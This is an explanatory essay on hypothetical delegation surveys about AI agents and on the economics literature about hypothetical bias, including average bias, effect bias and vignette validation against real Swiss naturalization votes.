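# Do Hypothetical Delegation Scenarios Predict How People Want AI Agents to Behave?

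## What do delegation scenarios ask, and what are they supposed to predict?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for a person, taking actions such as sending an email, buying a ticket or deleting a file. That person is called the principal. People who build agents need to know how much principals want an agent to do alone and when it should stop and ask. Researchers often study this with delegation scenarios, in which they describe a task an agent could do, then ask people what the agent should do or what they would let it do.

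*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) begins with a woman called Maya, whose agent has drafted a reply to her landlord and rebooked a cheaper flight for her sister's wedding. She approves both with a tap. A survey about that flight could ask whether respondents would use an agent for this at all, how much of the job they would give it, and whether it may see their passport. It could also ask whether the agent may pay on its own or should show an approval prompt, which is a request for permission before it takes that one action, and whether their answer would change if the new ticket were nonrefundable. Each question takes a few seconds to answer, which is much of the method's appeal, but the answers don't affect any real booking.

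A stated preference is what people say they want or would choose, while a revealed preference is what their actual choices suggest they want. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* that much research on delegation captures stated preferences, which may not match the decisions people make in real time. So they watched 21 chess players share a game with an AI partner. On every turn, the player either named the type of piece to move and left the move to the AI, or let the AI name the piece and made the move. The researchers recorded more than 1,100 decisions to keep or switch roles.

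For decades, economists have studied hypothetical bias, the difference between results obtained with and without real stakes. Real stakes are consequences that follow from a participant's answer, such as money, harm or an executed action. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, call hypothetical bias arguably the most fundamental problem for survey methods of this sort.

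Two designs are common. In a vignette study, people judge short written cases whose details the researcher varies systematically, for example the same flight with a refundable and then a nonrefundable ticket. In a role-play study, people act as a user with a task, an identity or data that are not their own. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer-science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that could actually send emails and write files, but they worked from written scenarios with made-up documents and a test email account.

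### What 289 people said about imagined agents

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 adults in the United States, all of whom had used AI before. They wrote 45 scenarios, five in each of nine domains: household, workplace, travel, physical health, mental health, learning, creative work, communication and personal finance. Each respondent judged one randomly chosen scenario per domain, which produced 2,601 evaluations and let the researchers compare each person's answers across domains.

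The scenarios were very short. The one closest to Maya's flight reads "Finding and booking flights, hotels, and transit based on constraints and preferences" and appeared beside an AI-generated picture of the activity with no agent in it. Respondents had already read a definition of an AI agent as a program that can interpret inputs, make decisions and take actions independently. They then answered the main question, which was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from "None" (scored 0) to "The entire amount" (scored 4). They also rated their trust in an AI agent, in a human worker and in a team of the two. Other questions covered who should lead, how much collaboration the task needed, privacy, expected savings and costs, whether life would become less fulfilling, whether the agent would serve its provider's business goals, and what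 respondents would pay.

Travel scored highest, with a mean of 2.40, just ahead of communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support scored lowest, at 1.51. Flights and landlord emails are therefore in the domains people most want to hand over, but respondents wanted the AI to do everything in only 21.1% of travel answers and 25.3% of communication answers. On a five-point scale, respondents trusted an AI agent alone less (3.02) than a human worker (3.41) or a human-AI team (3.43).

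Wheeler and colleagues also looked at which answers were associated with wanting to delegate more, holding the other measures constant. Each extra point of trust in the agent was associated with about 0.47 of a point more delegation. People also wanted to delegate more if they wanted the AI to lead, had used AI for the task before or expected to save money, and less if they feared a less fulfilling life. Privacy concern differed a good deal between domains but explained no further variation in delegation.

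The trust result is a little odd because respondents were told to suppose that the AI could do the whole task, yet those who doubted the agent still wanted it to do less. Some of that doubt may be about whose interests the agent serves and have little to do with its skill. But many respondents seem not to have fully accepted the premise. If so, their answers mix what they want with what they guess today's agents can do, and those guesses will soon be out of date.

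Respondents who wanted at least some AI involvement also described in their own words how the AI should do the task. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2% described help or collaboration, 48.0% described the AI carrying out the task itself, and 25.6% described both. Wheeler and colleagues read this as a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and the person keeps the final say. One respondent wanted a scheduling agent to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Only 8.8% of the answers explicitly included a right of review, approval or override. The survey is weak evidence about approval prompts because the question did not mention approval, and leaving it out of an answer does not show that a respondent would be happy without it.

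The stated prices are even less reliable. The median respondent said they would pay $10 for a task as a one-time service or $5 a month for a subscription, but more than a quarter of the one-time answers were zero, and one answer was $200,000. Respondents faced no consequences for the prices they entered. Economists prefer incentive-compatible designs, in which participants do best by answering truthfully. In most of these designs, a person who names an absurdly high price risks having to pay it.

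The study's main limit, which Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody in it used a working agent for these tasks. Preferences may change once people experience real errors and benefits, and the hassle of using one.

### Permissions for an assistant that does not exist yet

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked a narrower question, about which data an agent may use, and tried harder to make the situation feel real. They recruited 205 people in the United States, kept 203, and built a website on which participants trained a "futuristic personal assistant". Participants first picked the tools and data the assistant would need for various requests. They then answered 20 permission questions, with four options for each piece of data: always share it, share it but ask next time, withhold it but ask next time, or never share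 it. Apart from "never", these are the options OpenAI offered in its custom chatbots, so the answers look much more like actual settings than a rating from 0 to 4 does. In five of the questions, the researchers included data the request did not need and warned participants to be careful.

The domain mattered here too. Participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of the data in entertainment and 22.2% in finance. For a travel-booking tool, they chose "always share" 32.6% of the time and "share but ask next time" 45.4% of the time. When the assistant requested travel documents, such as passport scans, from cloud storage, they chose "always share" only 17.8% of the time. So a person who is happy to let an agent book a flight may still want it to ask every time before using their passport scan.

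Wu and colleagues then built a model that predicted each participant's decisions from that person's other answers and from those of similar participants. It was right 85.1% of the time on answers the researchers had held back from the same study, which lasted about 18 minutes. This accuracy means that people answer consistently within one sitting, but it does not show what they would do if a real assistant asked for their passport.

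The test was also easier than it sounds, because Wu and colleagues scored only the "always" and "never" answers and left out the two ask-next-time options, which made up more than half of participants' choices. Of the remaining answers, 69% were permissions to share, so predicting "share" every time would have been right 69% of the time. The model was right 66.9% of the time without any record of a person's earlier decisions. It did better than the constant "share" prediction once it had that person's answers to other questions in the same study.

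Researchers can also survey people who have experience with agents' permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, asked 107 people its permission questions after a screening question about whether they had noticed agents asking for permission. Their answers are still stated preferences, but they draw on prompts these people have seen.

### What the answers might be meant to predict

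Papers on delegation often say that they measure what people "want" from agents without defining "want." The word could mean at least five things, and each needs its own check.

| Target | In the case of Maya's flight | What would show whether a survey answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| The choice to delegate | Does she give the agent the job at all? | Whether she hands over a real booking |
| The instructions given | "Under $300, no overnight layover" | What she tells the agent when it is about to book |
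| The permissions set | Access to her passport and card, payment without asking | The settings she chooses and the prompts she approves |
| Later satisfaction | Is she glad she let it? | Her verdict after seeing what it did |
| Considered preference | What does she endorse after relevant experience and reflection? | Her view after several trips and some thought |

A study can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Responses to the survey by Wheeler and colleagues suggest this even without a comparison with behaviour. People wanted the AI to do the most in travel, but the median one-time price for a travel task was $5, tied with mental health for the lowest. Workplace tasks scored below most domains on delegation but had the highest median price, $15. Using the survey to predict which agents people would use would therefore produce a quite different ranking of domains from using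 it to predict which they would buy.

People can also be unhappy with an agent that did what they told it to do. Pochampally and colleagues had students delegate five tasks to an agent, including drafting and sending an email to a professor. For the email, students rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 out of 5, the highest of the five tasks, and their trust at 3.10, the lowest. Across the study, students expressed what Pochampally and colleagues call "delegation regret" when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even when they rated the result a success. A survey could therefore perfectly predict who would ask an agent to send the email, yet fail to predict who would be unhappy after it was sent.

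Haghani and colleagues found the same pattern in the older literature. In many studies, hypothetical answers were wrong about the total amount people would pay or how many would opt in, but not about the rate at which people trade one feature for another. If this also holds for the flight example, a survey might badly overstate how many people would use a booking agent but still be about right on how much extra they would pay to avoid a layover. It is unclear whether it does, since the studies they reviewed concerned things like food, transport and health care.

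Considered preferences are the hardest to predict, partly because people may not have formed them yet. *Beyond expert users* (2026) had people imagine that an AI shopping agent was helping them buy a sweater, and asked about ten features such as neckline, material and price. Participants could respond to each in four ways, only two of which counted as a settled preference. Many people have no view about necklines until someone asks, and some probably have no view about whether software may accept a two-hour layover to save $40. Someone who makes up an answer on the spot may give a different one next week. Behaviour isn't conclusive evidence of a considered preference either, because people can approve an agent's requests out of habit.

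### Averages, effects and individuals

Even if a researcher only wants to know whether people will let the agent pay for the flight without asking, the researcher must distinguish three kinds of prediction.

One thing the scenarios could predict is the average answer, such as the share of people who would allow an agent to act. Wheeler and colleagues report means of this kind for each domain. An airline deciding whether to offer the service would want an accurate estimate of this average. Average bias is the difference between the average answer without real stakes and the average answer with them. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, calls it "classical hypothetical bias".

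Scenarios can also be used to predict the effect of changing a feature. In Fitzgerald's example, a researcher wants to know how much a sustainability label adds to the price people will pay for food. Inflated prices are tolerable if the label adds the same amount when the money is real. If it doesn't, the difference is effect bias. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) includes pairs of scenarios that differ in one respect, such as whether an agent moves a file to the Trash or deletes it permanently. In 12 of the pairs, the agent is about to take the same action, but the user has either asked for it or asked for something narrower. For instance, the agent is about to move a meeting after the user has asked it either to do so or to look for conflicts in the calendar. Three annotators judged what the agent should do, and the share of their votes for going ahead fell from 80.6% to 52.8% when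 the user had not asked for the action. The prediction would be that real principals' willingness also falls by about 28 percentage points. Three computer-science students making judgments about someone else's calendar are weak evidence for that prediction, but it is clear and testable. Wheeler and colleagues cannot make a similar prediction because they chose their scenarios to cover common activities, and activities such as mental health and travel differ in too many ways to tell which difference makes people less willing to delegate.

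The last kind is one person's behaviour, such as whether a respondent who said "ask me first" in March will want to be asked in June. The permission assistant that Wu and colleagues have in mind depends on predicting this, since it would share or withhold one particular person's data.

A survey can misjudge how many people would allow an action and still correctly predict how much a change in the scenario matters. In an invented example, 60% of people surveyed say they would let an agent rebook a refundable ticket without asking, and 30% say so for a nonrefundable one. When the same people's own tickets are at stake, 80% and 50% allow it. The survey is 20 points too low both times, which is a serious average bias, but it has no effect bias, because the drop from the refundable to the nonrefundable ticket is 30 points in both the survey and the real decisions. Neither comparison shows whether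 the 60% who said yes to the refundable ticket are among the 80% who later allowed it. All of them might be, or a third of them might have refused, and the totals would be the same.

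## How far do average answers move when the consequences are real?

The 20-point gap in that example is invented. Economists have measured real gaps since 1972, but almost always with prices. A typical study asks people about their willingness to pay, the most they would give for something, and compares the answers with what people actually pay.

### How economists measure the gap

In the simplest design, one group says what it would pay for a mug, and a similar group answers the same question but has to go through with the purchase. Some studies ask the same people both questions. Researchers then divide the average hypothetical amount by the average real amount. If the hypothetical average is $9 and the real average is $6, the ratio is 1.5, so the hypothetical answers are 50% too high. A ratio of 1 means no average bias.

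Real buyers normally have a reason to name a low price, so researchers need an incentive-compatible method for the paying group. Brzozowicz and Krawczyk (2022), in *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical*, used the common Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. A participant names the highest price they would pay, and the researcher draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at or below the named price, the participant must buy at the drawn price. Otherwise there is no sale. Someone who values a mug at $6 might have to buy it for $8 if they say $9, or miss the chance to buy it for $5 if they say $4.

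The "real" choices in these comparisons are often partly artificial. Of the studies Haghani and colleagues reviewed, 39 used a laboratory or survey choice with consequences as their benchmark, and only seven used behaviour that researchers had observed without influencing it. In most of the environmental studies, participants paid with money the researchers had just given them. People may spend that money more freely than their own, in which case the measured gap is smaller than the gap between hypothetical answers and ordinary spending.

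### What the reviews found

Several teams have pooled these experiments in meta-analyses. The best-known figure comes from List and Gallet (2001), who covered 29 studies of public and private goods and concluded that people overstate their willingness to pay by a factor of about three. That is an overstatement of about 200%, but it is easy to misreport as 300% because the hypothetical values are about 300% of the real ones.

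Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003) rechecked List and Gallet's data in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* and confirmed that the factor is the hypothetical value divided by the real one. They also found two extreme ratios, 28.2 and 25.8, both from one study that used an open question for the hypothetical values and an auction for the real ones. The change of method may have caused much of the difference between those values. The 58 comparisons average about three, so those two ratios would make up roughly a third of the total. Without them, the average would be closer to two.

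Murphy and colleagues published their own estimate in 2005, using only studies that measured hypothetical and real values by the same method. The 28 studies gave 83 comparisons, with a mean ratio of hypothetical to real value of 2.60 and a median of 1.35. A few very large ratios can raise the mean this far above the median. For example, ratios of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 10 have a mean of 3.0, although four of the five are 1.5 or lower. They also found that the bias grew with the amount stated. Their simplest model predicted a ratio of 1.84 for a stated value of $7.18, the median in their data, and 2.59 for $26.55, the mean.

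*Hypothetical bias* (Foster and Burrows, 2017) drew on many more papers. Brzozowicz and Krawczyk give its result as a median overstatement of 39% across 77 studies, while Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2019), in *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, list the same review as covering 78 studies and 432 comparisons. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, analysed a different set of 77 studies, restricted to private goods of the sort people buy in shops, and found an average overstatement of 21%.

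The highest recent figure comes from Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues (2019), whose paper *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reviewed 50 papers containing 159 comparisons of hypothetical and real values. In the 84 comparisons that gave means for both, hypothetical values were 3.2 times the real ones on a simple average. The ratio was 1.79 when the review gave more weight to more precise estimates, which it could do for 54 comparisons.

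| Review | Evidence | Goods | Hypothetical value divided by real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 studies, 58 comparisons | Public and private | Mean about 3 |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 studies, 83 comparisons | Public and private | Mean 2.60, median 1.35 |
| Foster and Burrows | 77 or 78 studies, 432 comparisons | Public and private | Median 1.39 |
| Kanya and colleagues | 50 papers, 159 comparisons | Health, environmental and other | Mean 3.2, weighted average 1.79 |
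| Atozou and colleagues | 87 studies, 462 comparisons | Public and private | Mean 2.11, median 1.41 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 studies, 115 comparisons | Private consumer goods | Average 1.21 |

The reviews disagree much less than their headline numbers suggest. For an ordinary purchase, an overstatement of 20% to 40% is better supported than a factor of three. However, the six reviews cover overlapping sets of studies, so they are not independent confirmations. Results also vary greatly between individual studies. Kanya and colleagues estimated that about 97% of the variation between their 54 ratios reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. An average across such different studies is a poor guide to what a study of a new kind of good will find.

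### The field and the question both matter

Kanya and colleagues found the largest ratios for environmental goods, averaging nearly 6. In one study of rainforest protection, women's hypothetical offers averaged $27.97 and their real payments $3.23, while men's averaged $72.22 and $6.14. Reviews conflict on whether the bias is larger for public goods than for private ones. List and Gallet found less bias for private goods, Foster and Burrows found more, and in the data that Atozou and colleagues collected, the median ratio was nearly the same for both.

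Haghani and colleagues reviewed choice experiments, in which people pick between options that differ in several features, such as a cheap slow train and an expensive fast one. Eleven of the 18 consumer goods studies found strong evidence of bias, and 12 of the 14 transport studies found significant bias. The 15 environmental studies had mixed results, and seven of the ten health studies found very little bias or none.

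In transport, the bias often ran the other way. Drivers on a congested American road paid considerably more to save time than survey answers implied they would. In a laboratory experiment, the hypothetical value people placed on avoiding an unexpected wait was 70% of the real one. Haghani and colleagues suggest that people who are calm underestimate how much they will want to escape something unpleasant once they face it, which psychologists call the hot-cold empathy gap. In a similar experiment, people paid more to avoid eating a nasty food when they really would have had to eat it. So although people tend to exaggerate what they would pay for something nice, they can understate what they would pay to be rid of something annoying.

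The size of the gap also depends on the type of question. In an experiment with ribeye steaks, hypothetical answers greatly overstated how likely people were to buy a steak at all, and so how much they would pay in total, but did not significantly misstate how much extra they would pay for a better one. In a study of donations to restore land after wildfires, three times as many people opted in when they did not actually have to pay.

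Haghani and colleagues found little bias in health, while Kanya and colleagues, writing in a health-policy context, reported a ratio of 3.2. Most of this apparent conflict disappears once the environmental goods are set aside. Only nine of the 84 comparisons behind that ratio were about health, and they averaged 1.75. The weighted health estimate was 1.49 and rested on four comparisons from one study.

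The rest probably comes from what the researchers asked and how they checked it. Kanya and colleagues included only studies that asked directly about paying for things like mosquito nets and spectacles. The health choice experiments mostly tested whether people's choices between treatments or health plans matched their choices in real life, and many did not judge success by a price. The same split may also appear within the data that Kanya and colleagues collected. The original researchers judged the hypothetical answers valid in none of the nine cases where health studies compared average amounts, but in nine of the 16 where they compared the percentage of people saying yes.

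The evidence does not support always asking people to choose between options instead of asking for an amount. Murphy and colleagues found less bias with choice-based questions, but Schmidt and Bijmolt found the opposite for consumer goods, where prices inferred from choices between products were about ten percentage points more inflated than prices people stated directly.

### Averages that stay put

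Some average answers barely change when the stakes become real. Much of this evidence concerns discounting, or how much less people value a reward because it is delayed or uncertain. Someone who prefers $50 today to $80 next year discounts the future steeply. Haghani and colleagues describe a brain-imaging experiment in which the same people made such choices with imaginary and real money, and neither their discounting nor their brain activity differed significantly. Other experiments with money and food, including some on uncertain rewards, generally had similar results. In one exception, smokers discounted cigarettes more steeply when they might actually receive them, but discounted real and imaginary money similarly.

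Results like these have led some researchers to doubt that experiments need real stakes. Fitzgerald objects that matching averages do not rule out effect bias. The underlying answers can also differ even when the averages match, as a recent experiment on sharing money showed.

In *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) randomly assigned 1,195 people in the United Kingdom to one of three versions of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide a sum of money, here £1, with an anonymous stranger. In the first version, everyone's decision was carried out. In the second, one person in ten had their decision carried out, and in the third, all the money was hypothetical. People gave about 42% on average, and the average was nearly identical in all three versions.

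The individual answers differed more between conditions than the averages did. Hypothetical answers clustered on the equal split, which was 6 to 10 percentage points more common than in the paid conditions, depending on the comparison. They were less scattered than paid answers, although economists usually expect the opposite because people have less reason to think carefully when they aren't paid. The clearest fall in the hypothetical condition was among the few who gave everything away, and the extra equal splits did not come from people who would otherwise have kept everything. *Imagine being a nice guy* (Bühren and Kundt, 2015) had found something similar with other sharing choices, where even small real payments made equal splits less common and both spiteful and generous choices more common.

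When Brañas-Garza and colleagues repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 new participants, the average changed too. People gave 41.1% when the money was hypothetical and 31.4% when it was real. Those with a one-in-ten chance of real payment gave 42.4%, close to the hypothetical group. This suggests that people can behave as if real stakes were hypothetical when those stakes are too small or too unlikely. The comparison between £1 and £5 is less reliable than the comparisons within each experiment, because the experiments took place four years apart and the second group was about 12 years older on average.

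The researchers then gave 299 more people one of three versions of unpaid instructions and asked how likely it was that anyone would receive real money. The average estimate was 30% among those who read that payments were "hypothetical", 40% among those told to imagine the situation, and about 10% among those told plainly that the money was not real. Some of the "hypothetical" answers in this literature may therefore come from people who thought they might be paid, which would make the measured gaps between hypothetical and real choices too small.

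The same clustering could occur in delegation surveys, where the respectable middle answer is often that the agent should help but the person should decide. If people choose that answer for the same reason they choose the equal split, surveys would make them look more alike than they are, hiding both those who would let an agent do nearly anything and those who would switch it off. No one has shown that this happens with agents, and the finding by Wheeler and colleagues that people want "bounded autonomy" may be accurate. But an average near the middle of a scale can't show whether people want that arrangement or chose it because it seemed respectable.

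### Why hypothetical answers differ

Murphy and colleagues noted that no accepted theory explains hypothetical bias, and Haghani and colleagues list several possible causes, more than one of which may affect the same study. Their evidence concerns steaks, donations and toll roads, so we can only infer how each cause would affect answers about an agent's autonomy, meaning how much it may do without asking.

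**People say yes more often when they don't have to pay.** Someone who says in a survey that they would buy a $30 lamp still has the $30. In the data that Kanya and colleagues pooled, the odds of a yes were 2.37 times as high when the question was hypothetical. If half of people would really buy the lamp, about 70% would say yes in a survey. Surveys probably overstate how many people would use an agent for the same reason. The direction is less obvious for autonomy, because neither answer has consequences for the respondent. A respondent who lets the agent pay for flights without asking risks no money, which would push answers towards more autonomy. But one who wants to approve every step never has to answer the agent's requests for approval, which would push answers towards less. I expect the second effect to be larger for frequent, trivial actions and the first to be larger for rare, expensive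 ones.

**People want to look good.** Haghani and colleagues describe an experiment in which people overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign, but not what they would pay for an ordinary voucher. A generous survey answer lets people look and feel generous without giving any money. But real stakes don't always make people behave worse than they said they would. In one study, people were more willing to give someone else electric shocks in order to keep money when the shocks were real, but in another, people cheated less on a real maths test than they had predicted. With agents, the responsible answer is probably "I'd want to check it first", which would lower the autonomy people say they would give. Employees whose managers are keen on AI might feel the opposite pressure.

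**Preferences may not exist yet.** People who have never used a product have to guess how they will feel about it, and they learn more once they own it. In a study of consumers' preferences for socially responsible companies, a choice experiment predicted early market shares very accurately, but it could not reproduce how the real shares later changed. A survey about agents might likewise predict what people want in their first week with an agent but not in their sixth month. Months of uneventful bookings would probably lead people to allow an agent to do more than they had said they would, but one wrong nonrefundable ticket could lead them to allow much less.

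**Respondents may not think hard.** Brzozowicz and Krawczyk tested this by showing people an irrelevant high or low number before asking what they would pay for a product, such as a voucher for a portrait. The number made a substantial difference only when the question was hypothetical. They suggest that moving away from a number already in mind takes effort, and that people try harder when they might have to pay. Inattention could therefore shift answers about autonomy in either direction, depending on what the survey shows people. An example with a $20 spending limit would probably lead them to set stricter limits than one with $500.

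**Some people answer strategically.** People who think a company is using a survey to set a price have a reason to understate what they would pay, and drivers who oppose a new toll road can keep choosing the free route in their answers. Someone who wants a public project built may promise more money than they expect to hand over. If respondents think a developer will use their answers to choose an agent's default settings, they may ask for more approval prompts than they want, since they can turn some off later. Workers who fear for their jobs also have a reason to say that an agent should do less. Both motives would make people seem to want agents to have less autonomy than they actually want, though people eager for a more capable agent might overstate how much autonomy they want.

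Together, these causes could plausibly lead surveys to overstate how many people will use agents and understate how much freedom the eventual users will give them. This is only a guess about the direction of the errors, because none of these studies measured how strongly each cause affects answers to questions about control.

### Why no correction factor carries over

For prices, at least, the method of correction is clear. If stated prices for consumer goods are 1.21 times real ones, a researcher can divide a stated price of $12.10 by 1.21 and predict a real price of $10. Even this is risky for a new product, because the ratio varies so much. The prices that people gave Wheeler and colleagues for an agent's help are the closest match to this literature, but nobody has yet shown which ratio, if any, applies to them.

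People usually overstate how much they would pay for ordinary goods. Permission isn't measured as an amount, and it is unclear whether people overstate their willingness to give up control or their wish to keep it. Suppose 60% of respondents say an agent may rebook their flight without asking and 40% want to approve it first. If people overstate their willingness to give permission, dividing 60% by the weighted ratio of 1.79 from Kanya and colleagues leaves 34% who would really allow the rebooking. If they overstate their wish for approval, dividing 40% by the same ratio leaves 22% who would want to be asked and 78% who would allow it. The research on prices doesn't show whether 34% or 78% is closer to the truth.

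## Can a scenario study get the effects right when the averages are wrong?

Many vignette studies claim only that some feature of the task matters, for example that people want more confirmation when an action is irreversible. They need no correction factor because they don't estimate how many people would let an agent act. If the error is the same in the reversible and irreversible cases, it cancels out when the two are compared, as in the earlier example of refundable and nonrefundable tickets, but an error in only one case distorts the comparison. The average bias can't show whether the error is in one case or equally in both.

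### Two biases from four averages

Suppose researchers ask whether people want an agent to check with them before it acts. Half the participants consider a reversible action and half an irreversible one. Within each half, some know that the agent will really act on their own files and the rest are only imagining it. Fitzgerald describes experiments of this kind with one equation:

Y = a + b1 D + b2 S + b3 (D × S)

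Y is a person's answer, 1 if they want the agent to ask and 0 if not, so its average is the share who want to be asked. D is 1 if the action is irreversible and 0 if it is reversible. S is 1 if the stakes are hypothetical and 0 if they are real. Setting D and S to 0 or 1 gives the expected share in each of the four groups.

| | Reversible (D = 0) | Irreversible (D = 1) | Effect of irreversibility |
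|---|---|---|---|
| Real stakes (S = 0) | a | a + b1 | b1 |
| Hypothetical stakes (S = 1) | a + b2 | a + b1 + b2 + b3 | b1 + b3 |
| Hypothetical minus real | b2 | b2 + b3 | b3 |

Irreversibility adds b1 to the share of people who want to be asked when the stakes are real and b1 + b3 when they are hypothetical, so the effect bias is b3.

The bias is b2 for reversible actions and b2 + b3 for irreversible ones. The average bias is therefore b2 + E[D] b3, where E[D] is the proportion of cases that are irreversible. Most experiments on hypothetical bias change only the stakes, so they can't separate b3 from b2.

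Suppose that when the stakes are real, 20% of people want the agent to ask before a reversible action and 50% want it to ask before an irreversible one. Two invented surveys show how much the biases can differ.

| | Reversible | Irreversible | Average bias | Effect bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real stakes | 20% | 50% | | |
| Survey with cautious answers | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 0 |
| Survey with flat answers | 35% | 35% | 0 | −30 points |

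In the cautious survey, b2 is 30 and b3 is 0, so the average bias is 30 points. A developer using it would badly mispredict how many people want approval prompts, but would correctly learn that irreversibility adds 30 points. In the flat survey, b2 is 15 and b3 is −30. Half the cases are irreversible, so the average bias is 15 + 0.5 × (−30), or zero. Someone who checked only the averages would find 35% with both real and hypothetical stakes, conclude that hypothetical answers were fine, and then wrongly report that people don't care whether an action is reversible.

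The average bias also depends on which cases the researcher includes. If 80% of the cases had been irreversible, the same flat answers would have produced an average bias of 15 + 0.8 × (−30), or −9 points.

The cautious survey matches the real effect of irreversibility only in percentage points. Irreversibility makes people 2.5 times as likely to want a prompt when the stakes are real (50% against 20%), but only 1.6 times as likely in the survey (80% against 50%). A large average bias can also distort the difference in points if it pushes answers towards the end of the scale. If 85% of respondents wanted a prompt even for reversible actions, irreversibility could add at most 15 points, so the survey would understate the real 30-point difference.

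Researchers often overlook the difference between the two biases. Fitzgerald found that by June 2025, 46 articles had cited two studies in which real and hypothetical stakes produced similar average choices about risk and delayed rewards. Fifteen of those articles cited them to justify using purely hypothetical data.

The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted to delegate more of it. If experienced users predict their own decisions better than newcomers do, the real difference between the groups could be larger or smaller than the one measured in the survey, or reversed.

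### What happened when experiments varied both

An experiment can measure an effect bias only if it varies both the stakes and some other feature. Few experiments do this, and even fewer have public data, but Fitzgerald found three to re-analyse.

Ceccato and colleagues ran a dictator game in which people divided €5 between their own envelope and a stranger's. The money started either in their own envelope, so they had to give some away, or in the stranger's, so they had to take some. Fang and colleagues offered people a choice of two strawberry yogurts or neither, at four sets of prices. Some participants chose from photographs or nutrition labels, and others shopped in a virtual-reality supermarket.

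Enke and colleagues studied anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. They asked questions with answers between 0 and 100, such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. Participants first said whether the answer was above or below a number made from digits of their birth year and phone number. They answered one question without a reward, then another with a chance of a bonus for accuracy.

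The table gives Fitzgerald's estimates, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors. Each interval covers the values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Experiment | Observations | Average bias | Effect bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game: money starts in own envelope | 348 | 9.3 points (4.2 to 14.3) | −9.5 points (−19.7 to 0.6) |
| Yogurt: virtual-reality shop | 1,024 | 18.2 points (10.4 to 26.0) | 4.9 points (−10.8 to 20.6) |
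| Anchoring: anchor one point higher | 626 | 6.0 points (1.5 to 10.6) | 0.02 points (−0.13 to 0.16) |

People gave more away, bought more yogurt and made higher estimates when the stakes were hypothetical. All three average biases are clearly different from zero, but none of the effect biases are. In the dictator game, the two biases have opposite signs. The effect bias is slightly larger in magnitude, but its standard error is twice as large.

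The yogurt result is only weak evidence that a scenario study can get effects right when its averages are wrong. The estimated bias was 5 points for the effect of virtual reality and 18 points for the average, but the two biases don't differ significantly, and the data are compatible with a survey that overstates the effect by 20 points or understates it by 10. Hypothetical stakes also made the estimated effect look more precise, so a narrow interval in a hypothetical study doesn't show that real stakes would have produced the same effect.

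In the anchoring experiment, Fitzgerald reports that the effect bias is 99.7% smaller than the average bias. The difference comes mostly from the units, as Fitzgerald partly acknowledges, because the figure compares a one-point change in the anchor with a complete switch from real to hypothetical stakes. For a 50-point change in the anchor, the effect bias would be about 1 point, with an interval from about −6 to 8. Some of the average bias may also come from question order, because the question without a reward always came first. The pricing experiment by Brzozowicz and Krawczyk is better evidence that stakes can alter anchoring.

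Estimates of effect bias are imprecise because each is a difference between two differences, which takes a far larger sample to measure well than an average does. The algebra proves that average bias can't substitute for effect bias, but these three experiments are too small to show how much the two usually differ.

A vaccination study by Campos-Mercade and colleagues, which Fitzgerald also cites, shows much more clearly that a survey can get an effect wrong. People's stated intentions to get vaccinated were strongly related to whether they did. Yet a donation-based incentive significantly reduced people's stated willingness to get vaccinated and significantly increased actual vaccination. A policymaker who had tested it only in a survey would have rejected an effective incentive.

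### A survey that matched real votes

The best-known evidence in favour of vignette studies comes from Switzerland. Until 2003, some municipalities there held secret ballots on whether individual immigrants could become citizens. Before each vote, residents received a leaflet that briefly described the applicant, including their sex, country of origin, age, education, language skills and how well they had integrated. Thousands of applicants went through this process, so researchers can estimate how much each characteristic changed the vote.

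*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) recreated these decisions in a survey of 1,979 citizens, recruited at random in 2014 from the municipalities that had held the votes. The analysis covered respondents aged 30 or over who said they had taken part in such referendums. Each respondent judged invented applicants on ten screens, using one of five designs. One design described a single applicant in a paragraph, much like the original leaflet, and another described two applicants in paragraphs. Two more showed either one or two applicants in a table, a format known as a conjoint design. In these four designs, respondents could accept or reject each applicant. The fifth also showed two applicants in a table, but respondents had to choose one of them.

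In the real votes, country of origin mattered most. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be turned down than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. A high level of education reduced the chance of rejection by about 3 points, while sex, age and years in Switzerland made almost no difference.

The researchers compared 21 such effects between the survey and the votes. The table shows how far each design's estimates were from the real effects, in percentage points. It also shows how closely the rejection rates predicted from each design correlated with those predicted from the real votes, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

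| Design | Average error | Largest error | Correlation | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 | 9 | 0.75 | 56% |
| Two applicants in paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 0.49 | 63% |
| Two applicants in a table, must choose one | 4 | 21 | 0.58 | Not possible |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 0.44 | 72% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 0.49 | 70% |
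| Must choose one, university sample | 7 | 28 | 0.23 | Not possible |

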